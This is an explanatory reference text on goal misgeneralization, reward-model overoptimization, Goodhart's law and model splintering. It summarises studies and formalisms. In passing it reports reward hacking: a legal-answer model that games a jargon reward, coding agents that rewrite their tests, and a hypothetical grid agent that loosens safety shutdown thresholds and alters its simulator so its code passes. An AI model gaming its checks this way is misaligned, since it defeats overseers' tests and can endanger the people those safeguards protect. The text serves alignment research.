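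Without that program, the method had to estimate the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score so far. This version did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. High scores on the distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance, so the estimates were too low and the adversary missed much of the regret.

The approach also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels and that the trainer can produce them. If none of the available levels is distinguishing, as in the original CoinRun experiment, an adversary that only selects from them cannot find one. An adversary that edits levels can still succeed, but only if it can make changes such as moving the cheese away from the corner.

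### Goals left over from earlier training

The CoinRun agents had the same reward throughout, but developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to find another. They tested 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes that no agent had seen in training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

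The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and for 89.73% of held-out pairs they could use these scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than color, which seems to contradict the earlier result with the yellow star. This may be because their training goals were red, blue or black, so no two goals shared a color channel. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although the large number of training sequences partly makes up for this.

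Goals from the first stage often persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an agent attaches a number to each feature, such as "red" or "cross". An object's value is roughly the sum of the numbers for its features, and training on a goal raises those numbers until the object's value reaches a fixed target.

As a simplified example with this reference's own numbers, suppose the target value is 2 and the agent learns every feature equally fast. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its value is already 1 because it is red, so training adds only 1 more, raising "red" to 1.5 and "ring" to 0.5. The agent would now prefer a blue cross (1) to a blue ring (0.5), although its most recent reward was for rings.

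The researchers fitted the full model only to agents with one stage of training, but it could also predict the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order probably accounts for only a small part of the agents' preferences. Still, a correct reward in the last stage is not enough to ensure that an agent has the intended goal.

### Identical questions with different labels

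In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in a small language model. They labeled copies of the same multiple-choice questions A or B and trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers the questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the opposite. The trained model responded as each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label.

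The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. Afterward, it almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy rose to 63% under label A and fell to zero under label B, although the questions were identical. When they trained it on label B instead, it responded as Bob.

The model had answered 65% of the questions correctly before any of this training, so it did not lose its skill. Because the researchers had planted both characters, we can't infer from the experiment how often such failures arise naturally. But a model's score on a correct reward can clearly rise while the model fails completely elsewhere.

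In another version, the labels were years, and each character refused every question dated after a certain year. Training on questions labeled 2025 and then on questions labeled 2026 improved the model's accuracy for each of those years, but its accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Developers could easily have added questions labeled 2027 in advance, but they would find it much harder to reproduce the real differences between this year's tasks and next year's. Regular retraining on recent tasks may therefore still leave the share of distinguishing levels at zero.

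## Reward models: a proxy that fails when optimized

The CoinRun agents had a correct reward and learned to pursue something else. Language models, by contrast, often become very good at earning a reward that only approximates what people want. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and people are too slow and expensive to judge every response during training, so developers have a reward model judge the responses.

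### From human choices to a score

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

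If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

A reward model compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument might get the same score.

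Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its typical responses score higher. It usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model, so that training maximizes

average score − λ D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the trained one, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which de Blanc used to compare his two corridor models. It also roughly measures optimization pressure. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses.

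### The gold model

Measuring how a reward model fails would take a huge number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats one large reward model as the truth. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

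The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in gold score closely followed these formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The number a sets how fast the gold score grows at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling would do best at d = 2.5 and lose its entire gain by d = 5.

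Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The experiment used the gold model as the standard, so it leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they actually want. As an example of such a gap, Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

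Some newer training methods use people's choices directly, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In a simplified model, where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

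√min(log M, D)

Once the divergence D exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimization. The measured peaks fit √log M very well, although log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy models. Under either fit, extra feedback helps slowly. For example, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

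### Legal answers without an answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, studied a cruder proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted case citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. The reward was a hand-written scoring rule, not a learned reward model, but the true goal, answering correctly, was easy to check.

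During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer, stayed near zero.

The flat true reward hides a collapse. Before training, the model answered 90% of 320 test questions and got 50% of the total right. Afterward it answered only 11% and got 7% right. Right and wrong answers nearly canceled out both times, so the average true reward on these questions went only from about 0.10 to 0.03. (The averages are this reference's own calculation.)

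The model had instructions to put its answer last, but its responses grew until they hit the 256-token limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether it had learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. They trained only one model, with one random seed. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 was in place throughout and did not prevent the collapse.

Another score was meant to detect responses that looked lawyerly whether or not they were correct. It depended mostly on length, which training also rewarded, so it rose almost to its maximum along with the proxy and stopped being informative.

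By the check that Koch and colleagues used for CoinRun, the reward was at fault here, because the model scored very well on it.

### Selecting for noise

The four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant describe differ in why the proxy diverges from the goal. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.

Suppose the true quality G of a response and the reward model's error X are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score is M = G + X. If a response scores m, how good should we expect it to be? G and X have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to the total:

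E[G | M = m] = m/2

Gao and colleagues give the general rule. When both means are zero, it is

E[G | M = m] = m Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

If the error had three times the variance of the quality, we should expect only m/4.

Suppose we pick the best-scoring of 1,000 responses. Its score will average about 4.6 and its quality about 2.3. Picking by quality would have given us an average quality of about 3.2. (These figures are this reference's own.) Selection still helped, but less than the score suggests. Halving every score would give an unbiased forecast of quality, but we would still pick the same response.

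Selecting on a noisy score is enough to produce the gap between score and quality, without a distribution shift or a change in concepts. The 1,000 responses come from the same source as before, and the error behaves the same way at every level of quality. The winning response is unusual, but the rule m/2 already held before we selected anything. G also means the same thing throughout. In the control test, we pick a response at random instead, and the gap disappears because the expected score and expected quality are both zero.

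According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no inexact measure can avoid regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. But this effect alone can't explain the results of Gao and colleagues, because if the error were normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the expected gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose.

### A shift that the optimizer causes

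In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the proxy to values where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that was accurate only for ordinary cases, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure.

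Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better among the responses people compared, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons. They expect effects of this kind to be the main cause of the fall in the gold score.

This is a distribution shift in the sense defined earlier. Let x be a response and y the correct judgment of it. The optimized model writes different responses, so P(x) has changed, but the correct judgment of any given response is the same, so P(y|x) has not. The optimizer caused this shift, even if the users and their prompts stayed the same, and this is the main overlap between Goodhart effects and distribution shift.

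The control test can't separate Goodhart effects from distribution shift in this case, but each can still occur without the other. A reward model would misjudge a batch of very long answers from another source even if nobody had optimized them. The example with m/2 has optimization but no shift.

An optimizer's shift is also more dangerous than an accidental one, since it leads toward errors that raise the score. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one response in 10,000. A person who reads responses at random will rarely see one. Someone who takes the best of 10,000 will have at least one in the pool about 63% of the time, and will then probably choose it. (This comparison is this reference's own.)

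The gold model experiment also resembles CoinRun in part. The reward model's labels were correct by definition, and it worked well on responses like those it had learned from, but it generalized wrongly to others. In that sense, the reward model misgeneralized, and the language model trained against it showed a Goodhart effect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) likewise separates misgeneralization from a misspecified objective, and argues that strong optimization can make either one dangerous. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the concepts under which people discuss reward hacking, but using the terms interchangeably would hide that CoinRun's reward was never wrong.

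### Padding, altered grades and cobras

In the causal variant, optimization changes the proxy without advancing the goal. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length is a reasonable sign of quality. But padding makes an answer longer without adding information. Even one sentence of padding does this, so the effect doesn't require extreme values.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe several versions of Goodhart's law. A teacher who alters students' grades changes the measure directly. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills changes a shared cause of the scores on two tests, and one score may then be a worse guide to the other. Even perfect wind measurements can become inaccurate if somebody uses them to decide where to build windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind.

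The adversarial variant requires another agent with different goals, such as the people who bred cobras for the reward. That agent can produce any of the other effects on purpose. It might also wait for the first party's selection to do its work. Suppose a company hires everyone who scores highly on a test, and a fraudster knows that people with a leaked copy of the test will be overrepresented among those it hires. By recruiting accomplices from people who have the leaked copy, the fraudster can use the company's own selection to get them hired. (The example is this reference's own.)

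Gao and colleagues did not expect the models in their experiments to manipulate the reward model deliberately, because the models weren't capable enough. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were. Wang and colleagues' classification of reward hacking now includes coding agents that rewrite their tests.

### When large errors are common

How badly a proxy fails depends partly on how often it makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for financial returns. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

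El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call a Goodhart effect weak if too much optimization is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and distinguish four outcomes:

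| Outcome | What happens as we select for ever higher proxy values |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation disappears, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The example with m/2 is benign because expected quality rises without limit as m increases. But responses above a very high threshold have nearly equal scores while their quality still varies, so the score is little help in identifying the best of them.

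Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the effect is benign whenever the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, even if the two are correlated. In the m/2 example the variances are equal, but the same calculation works as long as the proxy was positively correlated with the goal to begin with. (This extension is this reference's own.)

Their example of a strong effect combines a light-tailed goal, with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Above a high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly

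(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. If η is 1 and b is 3, selecting for scores above 100 leaves an expected goal of about 0.0001. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is a consequence of the particular way the error depends on the goal. The example proves that strong effects are possible, but not that they are common.

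If a heavy-tailed error is independent of a light-tailed goal, selection does less damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that under some further conditions the goal's expected value ends up at its average without selection, because a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from a large goal value. Kwa et al. call this outcome catastrophic, but it is a weak effect in Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms.

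### Do penalties for straying help?

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the language model near responses that the reward model can score accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can't guarantee this if the reward has a heavy tail. For any average reward, however high, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

To see how, suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way except once in 100,000 responses, when it gives a response with a reward above one million. This raises its average reward by more than 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, the same trick would cost a divergence of about 10. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

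The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, gradually relaxing the penalty makes the expected goal grow without limit.

They checked two open reward models for heavy tails, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses that a chat model completed from random opening tokens. Most of the scores looked approximately normal, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that earned unusually high rewards. Using the best example 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The reward models were fairly small, and no search could cover all possible text, but the results suggest that the tails were light.

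Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because a reward model's errors are not independent of response quality. The features that cause a reward model to overrate a response may also make the response worse.

They give an example in which dependence alone breaks the guarantee. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses get exact scores. The proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed. But a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a lucky error than from a response whose quality is really 10. However high we set the threshold, the top scorers will be mostly mediocre. (The paper gives their expected quality in the limit as 0. By this reference's calculation it is 1, but the conclusion stands,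 because quality stops improving while the score keeps rising.)

Other penalties may handle heavy tails better. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that the gold score rose and then fell with a KL penalty and a heavy-tailed proxy. Penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large increases in probability, gave steadier results. According to *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot control, Huang and colleagues have shown that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. In the example with the one-in-100,000 responses, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million, because it squares the change in probability.

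The practical evidence for KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not produce a higher gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. *ARMOR* (2026) describes language-model training in which a KL coefficient of 0.1 allowed a brief improvement before the model became unstable, while a coefficient of 1.0 penalized all changes alike, including useful ones.

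*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy. It also notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning works without a KL penalty. Part of that training uses rewards based on fixed rules, so it doesn't show that a learned reward model would be safe without the penalty.

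Collecting new comparisons during training updates the proxy itself, because the reward model is trained on the kinds of responses the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total distance d over k rounds of new feedback would add b d log k to the gold score, assuming that a and b stay the same from round to round. The new comparisons would reduce extremal effects but not regressional ones, since comparisons of the same quality are just as noisy.

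### How much optimization is too much?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes what happens when an extremely capable agent optimizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. It first compares a robot with random controls, which will probably fall over and do little harm, to a superintelligent robot with a random goal, which could rearrange the world into something people would find worthless. The paper defines an agent's performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

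They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ (1/p) D(s‖ε)

Here s is the safety threshold, and ε is roughly the score from optimizing a random goal. D(s‖ε) is the KL divergence between two coin flips, the first with probability s of heads and the second with probability ε. A capable agent that tried to bring about a particular outcome would have some average chance of success across the environments it might face, and p is that chance for the easiest outcome.

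Suppose s is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. The proxy must then contain at least 4 billion bits of information about people's preferences, or about half a gigabyte. A single comparison provides at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in the gold-model experiment would fall far short. But half a gigabyte is not an impossible amount. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that millions or billions of terabytes might be necessary. The size of the bound depends heavily on p and ε, and nobody has measured either. (The example and this assessment are the reference's own.)

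The theorem also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows its environment and always finds the best policy for its proxy, and that whether an outcome is achievable is unrelated to whether it is desirable. It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but it still treats separate groups of outcomes as independent. People's preferences are probably much more regular than that, which would make a safe proxy easier to specify.

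Under these conditions, limiting the agent can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that even when a proxy can contain only a little information, optimizing some proxy with some amount of pressure improves on the starting point. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, but it doesn't specify how much pressure to use.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The formulas from Gao and colleagues and from Aouad and colleagues partly address this problem by predicting how far optimization can go before quality suffers. But fitting them requires a gold score, which developers don't have for the things people care about most. Maier and colleagues also consider strong Goodhart effects a plausible default.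 The results on tails don't establish this, since the proof of the strong effect depends on a specially constructed error.

### A clear goal and a bad proxy

A goal can suffer a Goodhart effect while its concepts remain clear. In the m/2 example, quality is a number with a fixed meaning. In the legal experiment, each question had a correct answer, and what counted as correct stayed just as clear during training. Gao and colleagues could plot the fall in the gold score because the gold model scored every response, including the strange ones that heavy optimization produced.

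Better concepts would not have helped much in these cases. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent may understand outages and safety as well as any engineer, but its reward depends on the number of outages and the test results.

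De Blanc's corridor is the reverse case, with no proxy to exploit but a goal that is undefined for the fifth cell.

The gold model could score any text, but a person may have no settled opinion about a response unlike any they have seen. If optimization leads to such responses, the proxy may score them wrongly, and there may also be no clear right score.

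## Red cubes and blue eggs: are these one problem or several?

The four problems may be less separate than their definitions suggest. In a short LessWrong post in January 2016, Stuart Armstrong asked whether an ontological crisis might be the same thing as bad behavior outside the training environment. In both cases, he argued, an AI has learned from partial data to respond to certain regular features of its surroundings, and it extrapolates imperfectly when those features are missing. In an ontological crisis, they are missing because the AI has discovered that they were never what it took them for, while outside the training environment they are missing because the AI has gone somewhere they don't hold.

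One commenter described a case that seems to involve both problems at once, in which an AI raised in a simulation learns that its universe is a pattern of data on a processor in another universe. Another commenter thought the two problems differ slightly. If an agent keeps labeled examples of the things it cares about, it can use them to redefine its terms after a change of ontology, because the things still exist and only the computation that identifies them has changed. Outside the training environment, the examples may not determine what the agent should do, and then only more data will help.

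The carbon-14 problem blurs this distinction, since it arises from a change of ontology but also calls for more data.

### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong later worked out a formalism for what he calls model splintering. In Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes this as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which somebody built a goal. A model in the formalism has three parts:

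M = {F, E, Q}

F is the set of features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to work, each a combination of feature values. Q gives the probability of some features given others. The formalism doesn't mention the true state of the world because Armstrong wants to compare one imperfect model with the next, rather than with an ideal one.

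His example is the change from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation, which accounts for differences between gases. For one mole of gas in a one-liter container at 27°C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres, whatever the gas. The van der Waals equation gives about 24.3 for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. (The numbers are this reference's own.) The new model has an extra feature, so what the old model treated as one environment is now several.

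A new model M* is a refinement of M if it covers at least the same environments and is at least as good, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. A map q takes environments of the new model to environments of the old one, and every old environment must have at least one counterpart in the new model. In the gas example, q drops the information about which gas is in the container.

De Blanc's φ also maps from new to old, but it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, while q picks exactly one. Unlike φ, q may also skip new environments that have no old counterpart, so it could leave out the cell that builders insert halfway along the corridor.

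Now suppose R is a reward defined on the old features. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new features that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that q covers. The equation puts no constraint on the environments that q skips. The refinement splinters the reward if several natural refactorings exist and they disagree. Armstrong's technical version only requires that there is no single natural refactoring, so it also includes goals that have none, like the believer's goal of serving God.

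The word "natural" is meant to exclude refactorings such as "count red objects, except the one that arrives at noon tomorrow". This agrees with "count red objects" on everything seen so far, and if it were allowed, every refinement would splinter every reward. Filan challenges Armstrong on this using the example of a bank balance. A person who has always wanted a high balance could in principle want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and the blockchain grows almost every day. Armstrong accepts that concepts splinter constantly in this sense, but he would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behavior hinted at one.

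That seems right, but Armstrong acknowledges that it relies on human judgment about which changes are relevant, and that his formal definition contains vague terms like "simply". He also leaves open how much disagreement between refactorings is too much. Splintering is therefore a matter of degree, and two people who applied the definition carefully could still disagree about a case.

Some concepts have already splintered. Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase people's honor. Honor has meant reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and other things, yet many people in cultures of honor would have felt sure it was one definite thing. Armstrong adds that telling Homer to use our concepts instead would not help, because ours will splinter too.

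### Two hundred objects on a conveyor belt

Armstrong's main example uses the objects from Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries*, in which a factory worker sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes. Imagine a machine that does this job and earns a reward for counting red objects. In training it sees 100 red cubes and 100 blue eggs. Later the belt carries 50 objects of each combination of color and shape. The machine's model may include color alone, or color and shape. (The numbers are this reference's own, but the four combinations are Armstrong's.)

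| | Training: 100 red cubes, 100 blue eggs | Later: 50 red cubes, 50 red eggs, 50 blue cubes, 50 blue eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Color only | "Count red" is the only candidate | "Count red" is still the only candidate |
| Color and shape | "Count red" and "count cubes" agree on all 200 objects | "Count red" and "count cubes" disagree on 100 of the 200 objects |

Moving down the table changes the vocabulary, and moving right produces a distribution shift. If we treat each object as a level, this shift fits the definition given by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the share of distinguishing levels rises from α = 0 to β = 0.5.

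The two rewards differ on the red eggs and the blue cubes. Both rewards add up to 100 on the later belt, as they did in training, so a supervisor who checked only the totals would not notice the difference.

We can apply the control test by supposing that the trainers really wanted cubes. Learning about shape during training does no harm, because the two rewards still agree on every object. The shift does harm even without a change of vocabulary, because a machine that sees only color now counts 50 red eggs by mistake and misses 50 blue cubes. So the failure depends on the shift, and the change of vocabulary helps, because a machine that sees shape could notice the problem. In de Blanc's corridor, by contrast, nothing shifted, and the change of vocabulary alone left the goal undefined.

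The machine that sees only color has no way to detect the shift. It saw 100 red and 100 blue objects in training and sees 100 red and 100 blue objects now, so for this machine P(x) is exactly the same. What has changed is P(y|x), because a red object used to be a cube every time and is now a cube half the time. It is in the position of somebody with the hospital records that left out how ill the patients were. Whether a change counts as a shift in P(x) or in P(y|x) can therefore depend on the agent's vocabulary, which is a reason to doubt that the two directions in the table are fully independent. (This analysis is the reference's own.)

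"Count red" and "count cubes" are not the only possibilities. Any reward of the form

a × (red) + b × (cube)

is a refactoring as long as a + b = 1, since it gives 1 point for a red cube and 0 for a blue egg. With half a point for each feature, a red egg is worth 0.5, which is the sort of compromise de Blanc's map produced for the middle cell.

The numbers can also be stranger. Armstrong gives an example of a learned reward in which color has the wrong sign. In the simpler case here, take a = −1 and b = 2. The machine behaves perfectly in training. It even copes if it sometimes sees only an object's color, because it can infer that a red object is a cube and is therefore worth 1. But once it has learned that half of all red objects are eggs, a red object of unknown shape is worth 0 on average and a blue one is worth 1. The machine now prefers blue objects, although its reward has stayed the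 same. (The extension to the later belt is this reference's own.)

Machine learning already has names for the tie between such candidates. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use "underspecification" for cases where several models are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in other ways that matter, such as performance on unfamiliar data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the version for goals "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves the general result that training in an ambiguous environment may lead to goal misgeneralization.

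One reader asked Armstrong what splintering adds to ideas like these. The best answer is probably that underspecification arises when we compare several models of the same inputs, whereas splintering arises when we compare one vocabulary with another. "Count red" is fully specified for a machine that represents only colors, and becomes ambiguous only when we ask what it should mean for a machine that also represents shapes.

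Considering only color and shape is also a human choice. Armstrong tells Filan about a set of images that each show two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could use any of hundreds of features, since each curve of each digit is enough to tell the images apart. Armstrong's group found that new, unlabeled images can show which of these features matter. If the program sees many images with a zero above a one, it should consider the top and bottom digits separately. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should divide the image differently. So an agent can learn which concepts it needs from a shift in what it sees.

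However, the machine can't learn from new images which concept its trainers had in mind. In Yudkowsky's essay, the factory sorts the objects because most bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, and both metals are useful. About 2% of the ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium, and the worker should put those in the rube bin, although they glow in the dark like any other blegg. Whether such an object is "really" a blegg depends on what one wants to know about it. If the machine's trainers care about palladium, then neither "count red" nor "count cubes" is right. The machine couldn't learn this from colors and shapes alone, but it might from the trainers' labels, since about two of the 100 blue eggs in training would have earned a reward.

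### Why the order of the moves matters

The machine can get from the top left of the table to the bottom right by two routes.

Suppose the machine learns about shape while it is still in training. It finds that every red object is a cube, so it could carry its reward over as either "count red" or "count cubes". When the mixed objects arrive, the two versions conflict, and the machine can recognize that it doesn't know which one its trainers meant.

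Now suppose the mixed objects arrive while the agent can see only color. It goes on counting red objects, half of which are now eggs. When it later learns about shape, its reward already applies to red eggs, so "count red" is the only natural way to continue.

Both routes have the same start and end points, and the trainers give the machine no further information on either. On the route that hides the ambiguity, the machine resolved it in favor of color only because it had no information about shape at the time.

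In Armstrong's terms, refactoring is transitive but natural refactoring need not be, so two natural steps in a row may not add up to a natural step from beginning to end. He concludes that an AI should look for splintering by comparing its current model directly with its model of the training environment, rather than starting from the most recent version of its reward.

The difference depends on which objects the map q covers. (This reading of the formalism is the reference's own, as is the rest of this part.) If the machine compares its final model with its training, q covers only red cubes and blue eggs, so the value of a red egg is undetermined. If it compares its final model with the color-only model of the mixed belt, q maps a red egg to "red", so the red egg must be worth 1.

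The same equation settles the carbon-14 question by default. The atomic model treats carbon-12 and carbon-14 as type 6. If q maps both to type 6, every refactoring has to value them equally, and the reward does not splinter. It splinters only if somebody restricts q to the ordinary atoms the programmers had in mind, which excludes carbon-14 even though it existed in 1900. The formalism can express doubt about carbon-14, but someone has to introduce that doubt.

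Armstrong's rule also needs a qualification. Suppose the trainers had stayed at the belt and kept rewarding the machine for every red object, including the eggs. That feedback would have been good evidence for "count red", and going back to the original training data would discard it. The source of the feedback matters, so an agent that updates its model every day and carries its reward over each time should probably keep a record of which situations people actually judged.

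### Black cats and white dogs

Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), commented that Armstrong's formalism has only a weak connection with distribution shift. His counterexample is a program that classifies 100-by-100-pixel color pictures as cats or dogs. Its features are the possible pictures and the two labels. It trains only on black cats and white dogs, so it learns to classify by the animal's color. It then receives pictures of white cats, black dogs and cats that look a bit like pandas.

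The program's inputs now come from outside its training distribution, so it will make many mistakes, but its features and probabilities are the same. At 24 bits per pixel there are 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, and pictures of white cats were always among them. In the table, this program moves right but never down.

Holtman suggests that a learning system causes its own splintering, whereas leaving the training distribution is something that happens to it. Alternatively, one could say that splintering has two causes, new situations and certain model updates. He notes that some of Armstrong's measures of splintering would respond to either cause, and others only to the updates.

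Part of the disagreement is about words. Armstrong's definition allows a refinement that keeps the features and only enlarges the set of environments, and he gives the move from a training environment to a wider test environment as an example. By that definition the classifier's model undergoes a refinement although the classifier has done nothing. Holtman uses the word for changes that the learning system makes. So the formalism treats the two problems alike because Armstrong defined it to, and it can't count as evidence that they are alike. (This diagnosis is the reference's own.)

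Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since insights about one situation may apply to the other. Holtman answered that it matters for prevention. To keep a system from leaving its training distribution, one might improve its environment or give it a way to detect the change. To prevent dangerous splintering during learning, one would add something to the learning system itself. He agreed that once things have gone wrong, the options may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said he was more interested in what the agent itself could do at that point, perhaps asking people or acting cautiously, ideally without being switched off.

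Holtman's own proposal for the learning system shows how different the preventive measures can be. His agent plans with a world model that people may be unable to interpret. The designers require only that the model contain a function for reading off predicted sensor values, and that these predictions match what the real sensors would register after any action. The reward function uses only those predicted readings, so it stays well defined for the same reason that AIXI's does.

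If we gave the machine at the conveyor belt a reward of this kind, tied to the "red" signal from its camera, the reward would still be defined even if the machine's model of physics changed completely, but the machine would also keep counting red eggs. Adding a few correctly labeled red eggs to the training data would settle whether color or shape matters, but it wouldn't help an agent that is about to discover that matter is made of quantum fields. This comparison is original to this report. Holtman seems to be right about prevention.

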